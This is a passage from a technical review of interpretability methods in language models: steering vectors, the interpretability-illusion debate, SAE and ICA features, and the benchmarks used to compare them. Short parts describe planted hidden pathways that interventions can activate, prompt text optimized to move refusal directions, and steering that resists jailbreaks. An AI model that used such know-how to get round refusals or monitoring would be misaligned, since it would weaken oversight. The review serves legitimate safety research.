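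Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They argue that information can be distributed over several neurons, including some that look irrelevant alone, and that a method should be able to find it. They applied the test in the table to the copying network. Removing the disconnected part of the third neuron's direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this vector produces only 20% of the intended change, so the test classifies the third neuron's direction as an illusion even though everyone agrees that it carries the signal.

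The third neuron's patch keeps 20% of its effect only if the remaining vector isn't rescaled to length 1. With rescaling, the patch has its full effect, but so does a patch along the supposedly illusory direction, because both leave a vector pointing along (0, 2, 1). Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the third neuron. The test therefore can't identify the right direction in this network, with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues had already noted that a rotation of the three neurons exchanges the roles of the directions, so we can't tell from this example alone which one is real.

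The argument about GPT-2 is less one-sided. Wu and colleagues found that patching the neurons changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they consider a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components contribute to this answer, so one that consistently moves the model halfway can matter even if it doesn't change the answer by itself. Neither view supports treating the neuron direction as the place where GPT-2 normally stores name order. The two groups mostly disagree about whether to call it an illusion or a discovery about what the network could compute.

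### How common are hidden pathways?

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that common interventions often produce unnatural activations, even when they only move activations along a difference of means. This can be harmless, for example when the unusual part of the activation has no effect on the output, but it can cause problems if it triggers a pathway that natural inputs don't. Someone who wants to steer a model may not care which pathway produces the output, but a claim about how the model normally works depends on it.

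Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured this problem by adding extra computations to four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. These hidden pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so they didn't change normal behavior, but an intervention could activate them. The researchers ran about 1.4 million interventions and switched the pathways off to determine which successful interventions depended on them.

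Optimization readily found the planted pathways. When these pathways were present during the search and pushed individual neurons outside their usual range, 81–100% of DAS's successes on a task about choosing "he" or "she" relied mainly on them. Checking that the changed activation looked natural didn't help rule out these successes, because interventions that worked through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations on this task than other successful interventions.

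The results for unmodified models are more reassuring. In GPT-2 and two Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on unusual activity in later neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, about 30% of DAS's successes on subject–verb agreement at the final token did, when DAS couldn't use the main directions of variation or the direction it had found earlier. These cases are only candidates for hidden pathways, since nobody knows the true mechanism in an unmodified model. The low rates in the other models aren't conclusive either, because the test for unusual activity often missed planted pathways that kept each neuron within its usual range.

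Refusal cones are found by a similar kind of optimization, which could exploit the same weakness. Wollschläger and colleagues did find that text in a prompt could change how strongly activations expressed one of their independent directions. But they optimized the text for this purpose, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model uses the direction when it refuses an ordinary request.

### The claim that steering vectors are non-identifiable

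Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make a more general claim. They argue that infinitely many steering vectors have the same effect on the output, so no behavioral experiment can identify the right one. Their proof uses the Jacobian J, a table of how much each output score (or logit) changes per unit of change in each entry of the activation. For a small steering strength α, adding αv to the activation changes the logits by about αJv. If some vector v₀ has no effect, then Jv₀ = 0 and

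J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

So v and v + v₀ have the same effect. The set of all such v₀ is called the null space of J.

The algebra is correct, but it applies only if the Jacobian J has a nonzero null space. The shape of J doesn't guarantee one, because a language model has far more possible output tokens than activation entries. J also differs between prompts, and v₀ would have to leave the output unchanged on all of them. Makelov and colleagues looked in GPT-2's residual stream for a subspace that affects no later component and found none. A model may respond very weakly to many directions, but vectors that differ only along those directions are only approximately equivalent.

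The proof also establishes less than the paper's title suggests. If J were the same for every prompt, two vectors with the same effect could differ only by a vector in J's null space, so measuring all the logits would determine v except for the part that has no effect. This ambiguity is much milder than the one in the toy refusal model, where different directions all cause refusal but change the output in different ways.

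### Checking the experiments

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested their claim on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with five traits, such as formality and politeness. For each trait, they computed a difference of means v, then compared steering with v to steering with v plus a random perpendicular vector. They measured the difference with Cohen's d, which is the gap between two average scores divided by the scores' typical spread. With ten random vectors per trait, d averaged 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. Sampling noise alone would give about 0.11 for two independent sets of 100 scores, so these results are close to what would appear if the random vectors had no effect.

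However, the perpendicular vectors had length 1, and the paper doesn't give the length of v. If v had length 10, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 would turn it by less than 6 degrees. We would then expect almost the same behavior even if the trait depended on exactly one direction.

Not all the results support equivalence. In a test on several kinds of prompts, Cohen's d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to greater variance in the classifier scores for these traits. But Cohen's d is the difference in averages divided by the standard deviation, so more variance would make it smaller if the difference stayed the same.

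One study compared steering with the difference of means to steering with a principal component of the activations. The cosine similarity between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but their effects differed little, with Cohen's d below 0.27. For sentiment in Llama, d was 0.19 even though the vectors pointed partly in opposite directions. Very different vectors may steer equally well, or neither may have had much effect at the strength used. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations because it doesn't include the unsteered model.

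The logit measurements are more informative because here the perpendicular vector had the same length as v. The table gives distances between sets of logits. The last column is a prediction, which I explain below the table.

| Model and trait | Steering with v instead of not steering | Adding a perpendicular vector to v | Replacing v with a random vector | Predicted distance for the replacement |
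|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, formality | 43.7 | 40.9 | 57.8 | 59.9 |
| Qwen, truthfulness | 113.1 | 118.2 | 165.9 | 163.6 |
| Llama, formality | 119.1 | 64.4 | 136.6 | 135.4 |
| Llama, truthfulness | 206.0 | 121.3 | 226.7 | 239.1 |

Venkatesh and Kurapath divide the second distance by the third. The ratio is 0.67–0.73 in Qwen and 0.47–0.68 in Llama, and they interpret values below 1 as evidence that perpendicular additions preserve the output. But geometry predicts such values. Adding a perpendicular vector makes one change, while replacing v makes two, because it removes v and adds something else. If the two changes have unrelated effects, their sizes combine like the sides of a right triangle:

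replacement distance ≈ √(first distance² + second distance²)

This gives the last column, whose values are within about 7% of the measured ones for nine of the ten combinations of model and trait, and within 15% for the other. If v and the perpendicular vector have equally large effects, the ratio is 1/√2, or 0.71. The result for Qwen is almost exactly that, and a model with no null space would give the same number.

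The distances in the second column test the theory, because they would be close to zero if the perpendicular vectors were in the null space. They were 85–105% as large as the effect of v itself in Qwen and 54–84% as large in Llama, so adding the perpendicular vectors changed the output substantially.

The paper estimates that 86–94% of activation space has no effect on the output. Its stated formula subtracts the effective rank from the number of dimensions, then divides the result by the number of dimensions. For Llama, with 4,096 dimensions and an effective rank of 57, this gives 98.6% rather than the reported 94.3%. For Qwen, with 2,048 dimensions and an effective rank of 139, it gives 93.2% rather than 86.1%. The reported figures match a calculation that uses 1,000 dimensions for both models.

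The estimate would still be unsound with correct arithmetic, because the effective rank comes from the covariance of activations on 200 prompts. With so few, at least 95% of Llama's dimensions would appear empty whatever the model computed. More importantly, covariance measures where activations vary, while the Jacobian measures where changes affect the output. Using covariance would misclassify both neurons in the copying network, since the first varies without affecting the output and the second has the largest effect but never varies. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they didn't verify the connection between covariance and the Jacobian.

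Their broader warning still holds, mostly because of other evidence. Matching scores on a behavioral test don't identify a unique direction. The toy refusal model shows this, and in real models many different vectors induce the same behavior. It is not true, however, that most of activation space has no effect on the output, or that experiments with full access to the logits can't distinguish one direction from another.

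### Some directions have larger effects than others

For all five traits, steering Llama with the difference of means changed the output more, measured by logit distance, than adding a perpendicular vector of the same length. This is some evidence in favor of the difference of means, since we wouldn't expect it if the direction were just one of many interchangeable vectors.

A more direct experiment measured how far an activation has to move before the model responds. For Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 1.7B, the researchers computed the difference in mean activations between English and Mandarin, Python and Haskell, and male and female prompts, using two groups of 30 matched prompts for each pair. They then rotated the activations of ten new prompts toward one of these directions in an early layer, keeping the length of the activations constant, and measured the change near the end of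 the model.

Moving an activation in a random direction had little effect on later activations until the change passed a threshold. Later activations began to change substantially at much smaller angles when the direction was a difference of means. Directions from sparse autoencoders mostly behaved like random ones. The random directions were differences between activations on ordinary text, which makes them a stricter control than arbitrary vectors. In Gemma, the result also held when the researchers measured output probabilities, let the length of the activation change, or intervened at a later layer.

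One explanation is that the model suppresses small disturbances but responds to movement along a direction it uses. It would need to suppress them if overlapping concepts constantly interfere with each other. This could also explain, without assuming a null space, why Venkatesh and Kurapath's short perpendicular vectors barely affected trait scores while their longer ones changed the logits.

The experiment supports differences of means in a way ordinary steering doesn't, because it compares the model's sensitivity to different directions instead of only checking for an effect. However, it covers three concepts with large, obvious differences, and the researchers describe the results as preliminary. It also didn't test neighboring directions. In the toy refusal model, (1, 0, 2) would beat most random directions because its cosine similarity with (1, 0, 1) is 0.95, but it isn't the direction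 the model reads. To locate that direction, researchers would have to rotate the difference of means slightly and check whether the response weakens whichever way they rotate it.

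## Benchmarks against sparse dictionaries and other methods

Benchmarks test many methods on the same concepts, so they can show whether a mean or a principal component outperforms the alternatives. The main alternative is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which makes very different assumptions from PCA.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE rewrites an activation x in two steps. The encoder computes a number for each latent:

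z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

The function σ sets small values to zero. In GemmaScope, the public SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, each latent has its own threshold, and any value below it becomes zero. The decoder then multiplies each remaining number by that latent's direction and adds up the results:

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training minimizes |x − x̂|² plus a penalty proportional to the number of nonzero entries in z, which pushes the SAE to reconstruct each activation accurately from few latents.

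Suppose three concepts in a two-dimensional space have directions (0, 1), (0.87, −0.5) and (−0.87, −0.5), each 120 degrees from the others. If only the first concept is present, with strength 2, the activation is (0, 2). An encoder that takes the dot product with each direction gets 2, −1 and −1. Setting the negative values to zero leaves 2, 0 and 0, from which the decoder reconstructs (0, 2) exactly. If the first two concepts are both present with strength 2, the activation is (1.74, 1), and the encoder gets about 1 for each of them instead of 2. The method therefore depends on concepts rarely occurring together.

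PCA can't find these three directions because it returns at most two in a two-dimensional space. If the concepts are equally common and equally strong, the variance is the same along every axis, so even those two are arbitrary. PCA also gives nearly every component a nonzero score on every activation.

Unlike principal components of activation differences, an SAE's latents are usually learned from general text, so they don't depend on anyone's choice of contrast set. But training doesn't label the latents, so someone who wants a refusal latent has to look for it afterwards. Each latent also has an encoder direction, used to compute its activation, and a decoder direction, used to reconstruct the model's activations, and the two can differ. Researchers usually steer with the decoder direction.

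### AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with simpler methods on 500 concepts, using two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. For each concept, a language model wrote 72 responses that included it, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary ones. The supervised methods learned from these 144 labeled examples.

The detection test measures how well a method recognizes the concept in new text. Some texts use a related word in another sense, to catch methods that only match words. The score is the probability that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. In the steering test, the model receives ordinary instructions while the method pushes it to mention the concept. Another language model gives the answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for mentioning the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean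 of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained for both tests) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| PCA on differences between random pairs | 0.712 | 0.127 |
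| PCA on texts with the concept | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe was the worst steering method in the table but nearly the best detector, which fits the earlier point that a probe's weights are not the same as a difference of means. A classifier that only counted words, without using the model's activations, scored 0.914 on detection, so a high detection score isn't evidence that the model uses a direction.

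Neither version of PCA used matched activation differences. One finds the main variation among activations on texts that contain the concept, after subtracting their average, and never compares them with texts that lack it. The other, Wu and colleagues' version of the method from *Representation Engineering*, subtracts activations but pairs them at random from the whole training set. If h and h′ are independent draws, the average of (h − h′)(h − h′)ᵀ is 2Σ, where Σ is the covariance of all the activations. Apart from scaling each difference to length 1, the method is therefore equivalent to PCA on the pooled activations. It loses the main benefit of matched pairs, which is that subtraction cancels their shared topic and wording. The low scores are good evidence against these two procedures, but little evidence about PCA on a carefully paired contrast set.

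### Was the comparison fair to SAEs?

The difference of means used 144 labeled examples of each concept, while the SAE used none. But the 500 concepts came from descriptions of the SAE's own latents, so each concept should have had a matching latent. Software wrote those descriptions from the texts that activate each latent, and they tend to concern particular words. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the descriptions partly explains the poor SAE results. When they used the labeled examples to choose latents, detection improved greatly but steering got slightly worse.

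Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, explain this by distinguishing latents that respond to the input from latents that affect the output. One latent in an early layer of Gemma responded to the word "primary". Amplifying it moderately did nothing, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school" over and over. Amplifying a latent in a later layer, whose decoder direction promotes "hair", made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair. To find latents that affect the output, the researchers compute an output score by amplifying each latent once on a neutral prompt and measuring how probable its associated words become.

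On AxBench's concepts, keeping only latents with high output scores made SAE steering two to three times as effective as Wu and colleagues had reported. But the filter itself contributed only part of this gain:

| Steering in Gemma 2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, strictest filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
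| Difference of means, as reported in AxBench | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Prompting, as reported in AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

At layer 31, most of the improvement appeared without the filter, so it must have come from other differences in the procedure. The filtered averages also leave out every concept whose latent failed the filter, while the scores for the difference of means and prompting cover all 500 concepts. The SAE may therefore have been scored on easier concepts.

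Later work casts some doubt on the filter. *From Input to Output* (2026) tested it on Gemma 2 2B with a measure that accounts for how many concepts each filter keeps. The paper's own method, which uses evidence about both a latent's inputs and its outputs, scored 30.5% higher than the output-score filter and 23.2% higher than no filter. By these figures, the output-score filter did about 6% worse than no filter. Combining latents isn't a simple solution either, since adding more of the top-ranked ones didn't steadily improve steering with any of the ranking methods tested in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026).

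Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, got better results by choosing concepts to suit the SAE. They measured how well each latent predicted the tags users gave to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They removed latents with low output scores and kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag for each site. Steering with these latents came close to LoRA, a common form of finetuning, though not to prompting. This is good evidence that some latents have the effects their labels suggest. However, safety researchers usually need a latent for a concept chosen in advance, such as refusal, and this result doesn't show that an SAE will have a good one.

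### MAxBench and the value of the mean

AxBench gives each method one direction per concept. *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) tests concepts with many values, such as animals, countries and days of the week. It compares ten methods on six concepts in four models.

Five of the methods describe a concept as an affine subspace, which is a subspace moved away from the origin. Its points have the form

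p = Lq + b

Here the columns of L are the subspace's axes, q is a list of coordinates, and the offset b is the average activation on examples of the concept. In PCA, the columns of L are the leading components of the centered activations. The other four methods use factor analysis, two kinds of probe, and differences between the average activations for individual values, such as "lion" and "parrot".

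To test a method, the researchers draw random coordinates q and move the model's activation h part of the way toward the resulting point:

h′ = (1 − α)h + αp

A good representation of animals should make the model mention different animals for different values of q. The final score is the harmonic mean of AxBench's three ratings and a diversity rating, also from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen 3.5 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B |
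|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.98 | 1.61 | 1.71 | 1.75 |
| Five affine methods | 1.54–1.59 | 1.22–1.26 | 1.17–1.23 | 1.35–1.45 |
| Random points around the offset | 1.39 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Difference of means (one direction) | 1.04 | 0.74 | 1.10 | 1.14 |
| SAE (several latents) | 0.99 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 1.25 |

Prompting was the best method in the three larger models. The affine methods beat single directions in all four models, and most of their advantage came from the offset. When Appapogu and colleagues set the offset b to zero and kept the same axes, scores fell in every model. The choice of axes hardly mattered, since the five affine methods differed by at most 0.1 within a model, less than the variation between datasets.

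The offset's importance makes sense if we rewrite the intervention as

h′ = h + α(b − h) + αLq

Averaged over neutral prompts, b − h is a difference of means, the concept's average activation minus the neutral average. PCA removes b when it centers the data. MAxBench adds b back, whereas AxBench used a component without the mean. This probably helps explain why PCA ranked near the bottom in AxBench but tied with the best affine methods in MAxBench.

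MAxBench can compare subspaces, but it can't test whether the individual components matter. The coordinates q have the same variance in every direction, so rotating the axes doesn't change the distribution of Lq. Any other set of perpendicular axes for the same subspace would get the same score as PCA's axes, apart from sampling noise.

The subspace itself seems to matter. Appapogu and colleagues also drew points around the offset in all directions, without using L. This did nearly as well as the affine methods in the smallest model but much worse in the others. The size of the noise may partly explain the gap. If each coordinate has the same variance, noise in all 4,096 of Llama's dimensions is 32 times as long as noise in four of them. Fluency fell to 0.64 in Llama and 0.27 in Qwen, as we would expect if the noise was too large. Random subspaces with the same offset and number of dimensions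 would be a better control.

The single directions were also at a disadvantage because they had no offset and their one coordinate came from the same symmetric distribution, so about half the samples would have pointed away from the concept. The researchers chose this over adding the direction because adding it made the model mention the same few examples repeatedly. Testing for variety therefore explains part of the gap between single directions and subspaces.

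A flat subspace isn't always the best shape. For days of the week, a curve fitted through the average activations for the seven days scored 1.93 in Gemma 3 27B, compared with 1.87 for prompting and 1.76–1.84 for the affine methods. In Llama, the curve scored lower than the affine methods.

### Mixtures of factor analyzers

If the location of a concept matters so much, it may help to divide activation space into regions. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, do this with a mixture of factor analyzers, which was also one of the ten methods in MAxBench. The model assigns each activation mainly to one region k and describes it as

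x = μₖ + Wₖz + noise

where μₖ is the center of the region and the columns of Wₖ, called loadings, are directions of variation within it. The researchers fitted up to 32,000 regions, each with ten loadings, to 100 million activations from general text.

One region in Llama covers kinds of fiction. Moving an activation toward the region's center promotes words such as "thriller", "horror" and "sitcom". One loading promotes words about fantasy, another words about television, and a third words about detectives and spies. Rotated loadings would fit the data exactly as well, so Shafran and colleagues treat the whole local subspace as the unit, even though the individual loadings look meaningful. When they had people and a language model label individual loadings, both rarely chose "no pattern", so it is apparently easy to name axes that the method can't identify.

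They also tested which parts of an activation carry particular information by replacing those parts and checking whether the model's answer changed as intended. For the continent of a city in Gemma 2 2B, the mixture was 86% accurate, compared with 70% for PCA and 72% for an SAE. Using only the centers of the regions was just as accurate. For the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question, using only the centers lowered accuracy from 80% to 39%. Some information therefore depends on which region an activation falls in, and some on variation within the region. PCA was more accurate than the SAEs on the multiple-choice task, with 78% against 65% in Gemma and 74% against 66% in Llama.

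Steering toward a region's center usually worked better than adding an SAE latent, and in Gemma it roughly doubled the median score. This agrees with MAxBench's finding about the offset. But the mixture's MAxBench scores ranged from 0.84 in Llama to 1.40 in Gemma 3 1B. MAxBench used one region per concept, but Shafran and colleagues found that related regions often lie next to each other, so a single region may cover only part of a concept, such as some of the animals or countries.

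### ICA Lens

Liu and Han's *ICA Lens* (2026) reports a test where the choice of axes does matter. They fitted independent component analysis (ICA) to a million activations per layer, collected on general text, from GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. This takes far less computation than training SAEs. GemmaScope trained each SAE on 4–16 billion tokens and used, in total, over 20% of GPT-3's training computation.

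ICA looks for axes along which scores are non-Gaussian. Liu and Han expected it to find meaningful directions because such a direction should respond strongly to a few tokens and weakly to the rest, which makes its scores very non-Gaussian. Standard ICA software often fails on language models because a few activations are extremely large, so they scaled every activation to length 1 and accepted a result once 95% of the components had stabilized.

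In a sparse probing evaluation, ICA consistently beat PCA and was competitive with public SAEs. For each category of text, the test picks the k components whose averages best separate that category from the others, then trains a classifier on those components alone.

If both methods keep all their components, the ICA scores are a rotation of the whitened PCA scores, so a linear classifier using every component could make the same predictions from either set. ICA can do better with a few components only if its axes match the categories better. So at least for activations on general text, the directions of greatest variance aren't the best axes for isolating concepts. The result doesn't show that ICA's axes are the true ones, because that conclusion requires assumptions about independence that real concepts may violate.

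Liu and Han also removed a few components at a time and checked whether this affected the intended category more than the others. ICA beat the SAEs when a small or moderate number of components were removed. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that this test has serious reliability problems at its standard settings. A variant of sparse probing was the most reliable measure Chanin tested, but even that had trouble distinguishing variants of the same SAE design. ICA's advantage over PCA in sparse probing is therefore more reliable evidence than its advantage over SAEs in the removal test.

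ICA and SAEs partly agree on directions. In a sample of ICA components from Gemma, cosine similarity with the closest SAE direction ranged from 0.09 to 0.73, with a median of 0.43. Among 16,000 random directions in a space of that size, the closest would typically have a cosine similarity below 0.1. The median match is far better than chance, but the two directions are still about 65 degrees apart.

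### Removing a concept without side effects

The language-model benchmarks mostly measure whether a method produces the intended change. *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026), which uses image models, also measures unintended changes. It removes a concept's direction from the representation of an image that doesn't contain the concept, then tests whether a classifier gets worse at an unrelated task.

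On photographs of faces, removing a difference of means lowered accuracy at classifying people as male or female by about 15 percentage points on average. Removing the direction from a linear support vector machine, a classifier similar to a probe, changed accuracy by only 0.02 points. One likely reason is that features such as mustaches and lipstick correlate with gender in the photographs, so the average difference between faces with and without mustaches includes much of the difference between men and women. A classifier can learn to discount that difference.

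But the direction with fewer side effects was worse at removing a concept in another test, where the researchers added watermarks that caused an image model to make mistakes, then tried to undo the damage. For two combinations of watermark and image, the classifier's direction left 39% and 69% of the lost accuracy unrecovered, while the difference of means left 11% and 19%. PCA on paired differences left 4% and 15%, the best results in the test, although its direction was poor at detecting the watermarks. On blurred or noisy images, the same method reduced accuracy further.

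### Usefulness and units

Prompting performs best in most of the steering comparisons without using a direction, so a high steering score can't by itself establish that a method has found a unit of the model. ReFT-r1 steered more than twice as well as the difference of means when both learned from the same labeled examples. But its training directly rewarded the intended output, so its direction may work partly through pathways that the model doesn't normally use.

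Directions can be useful even when prompting works better on average. Wu (2025), in *On representation steering*, reports that newer steering methods had narrowed the gap with prompting but not closed it. For suppressing a concept, however, one of these methods matched or beat the usual training objective, depending on the model, and resisted jailbreaks that defeat a prompt. A developer who needs reliable suppression can use such a method without knowing whether its direction is the only correct one.

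A benchmark can test whether individual components are meaningful units only if rotating the axes can change its score. Sparse probing meets this requirement for prediction. For steering, researchers could change one coordinate at a time within MAxBench's affine subspaces and check whether only one property of the output changes, such as the type of animal but not its size. If PCA's axes did no better on this test than random rotations of them, the subspace could still be useful, but there would be no reason to name its components.

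## Whether sparse dictionary features are better units

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) avoid one problem with PCA because their latents don't have to be perpendicular. Training also favors some axes over others, since it rewards describing each activation with few latents. These properties make latents more plausible units of the model than principal components, but experiments published since 2025 have found serious problems with treating latents as units.

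### How sparsity chooses axes

In the earlier example of two factors 60 degrees apart, harm moved activations along a = (0.87, 0.5) and role-play along b = (0.87, −0.5), while the principal components were (1, 0) and (0, 1). Suppose most prompts involve only one factor. A prompt with harm alone, at strength 1, has the activation (0.87, 0.5). Describing it takes one nonzero number with a and b as the axes, but two with the principal components. A penalty on nonzero numbers therefore favors a and b, which PCA can't return because they aren't perpendicular.

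If an SAE had these latents and they were labeled, a researcher could also compare the principal components with them and see that each component mixes harm and role-play.

But the same penalty can favor the wrong axes. When harm and role-play occur together at strength 1, the activation is (1.73, 0). Describing it takes two numbers with a and b but only one with the principal components, so the penalty would favor the components if most prompts combined the two factors equally. An SAE with room for a third latent can be sparser still by adding one along (1, 0) for harmful role-play. Every prompt then needs only one latent, although the data come from two factors.

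### Different seeds, different latents

If an SAE's latents were the model's own units, the SAE's random starting weights shouldn't much affect which latents it learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random seed. They paired the latents of two SAEs to maximize average cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of latents were shared.

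This standard is fairly generous because a cosine of 0.7 allows two directions to be 45 degrees apart. Smaller SAEs agreed more, with 42% of latents shared in a model of 160 million parameters. Even there, about 35% of latents appeared in only one of nine SAEs. Agreement improved with longer training and with an older SAE design that penalizes the total size of the latents' activations.

Many of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, but the second SAE had no similar latent. Failing to find a latent for a concept is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

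SAEs also need more data to learn reproducible latents than to score well on benchmarks. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on different amounts of activation data from Gemma 2 2B. On several standard measures, an SAE trained on 5 million activations came close to one trained on 500 million, but only 2% of its latents strictly matched latents in the 500-million SAE. With 50 million activations, 29% did.

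Two latents can have the same decoder direction and still be active on different inputs, so *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) compares their effects on the model's output. In image models, Li removed a latent, then separately removed its match from an SAE trained with another seed. A pair passed if the two changes in output differed by no more than half the size of the first change. In three settings, 12–70% of pairs passed. None passed when Li shuffled the pairs or matched latents to an SAE with random decoder directions. Some latents therefore have reproducible causal effects, though the share depends heavily on the model and layer. Researchers could run the same test on principal components from two halves of a contrast set.

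### Incomplete and divisible latents

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) ask more of units than reproducibility. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones).

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests completeness by inserting latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones, a method called stitching. If a latent duplicates information the smaller SAE already has, adding it should make reconstruction worse, because the SAE then counts it twice. If the latent is new, reconstruction should improve. In GPT-2 small, an SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 without a close counterpart in an SAE half its size, including one for "make sure". Adding such latents usually improved reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed some information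 entirely.

To test whether latents can be broken into smaller parts, the researchers trained a second SAE, or meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The meta-SAE represented each of the first SAE's 49,152 latents as a combination of about four "meta-latents" from a set of 2,304. For the Albert Einstein latent, these included meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

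The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so these lists of parts leave out a lot. They also don't show that the model builds "Einstein" from "scientist" and "Germany", since related concepts may just have similar directions. The result is still a problem for counting latents as basic parts, because a larger SAE can add a latent for a combination, like the one for harmful role-play above, without finding anything new in the model.

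### How much of the success is random?

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on artificial activations made from known features. Each activation combined about 20 of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, and some directions occurred thousands of times as often as others. They tested four SAE designs, all with the correct number of latents and level of sparsity. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents active on each input, recovered 43%.

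The missing features were mostly rare. In this experiment, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, so an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well while missing most of them. This matters for safety because the behaviors people worry about may be rare in the general text used to train SAEs. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but the other three designs still found almost none. An SAE can therefore identify the true features under favorable conditions, but you can't tell from its reconstruction score whether it has.

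Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with partly random baselines on real activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. The strongest baseline kept each decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. It scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained SAE. It also scored 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts with a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 for changing one fact about a subject without changing others.

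This baseline is only partly random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that point, which leaves plenty of room for learning. Fixing the decoder directions completely reduced performance more. Explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58 in one design, and scores for changing facts fell from above 0.7 to about 0.6. But completely fixed directions did as well as trained ones at detecting concepts in one comparison (0.70 for both). Among more than 70,000 latents, some will match a concept by luck. Korznikov and colleagues present the results as a criticism of the tests rather than of SAEs in general.

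### Unstable latents and stable subspaces

If a latent doesn't reappear with a new seed, it may be noise, or the new SAE may represent the same subspace with different axes. To investigate, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Removing stable latents damaged reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. They chose this ratio because unstable latents are active less often.

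The unstable latents did occupy a similar subspace across seeds. The subspace spanned by the leading singular directions of one SAE's unstable latents fit the unstable latents of other SAEs nearly as well as its own.

An artificial example shows how this can happen. Researchers made 100 features in 32 dimensions and put 20 of them in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but a latent for a feature in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Sparsity can't select the right axes in the plane because it has only two dimensions, and many different pairs of directions can produce the same activation.

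PCA has the same weakness when components have nearly equal variances. In both cases, the data determine a subspace much better than the axes within it. A researcher who finds an unstable latent related to deception should therefore make claims about its subspace, if that subspace is reproducible, rather than the latent. Stability isn't enough to make an SAE latent a meaningful unit either. The latent for harmful role-play could reappear with every seed, just as the principal components in the 60-degree example reappear in every large sample.

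The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker than that from the artificial example. In GPT-2, the unstable latents had an effective rank of about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for stable ones. Any two subspaces that each fill 60% of a space must share at least a third of their dimensions. The leading directions may also be similar across seeds simply because all the SAEs fit the same activations, which vary more in some directions than others. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that this mechanism explains every unstable latent.

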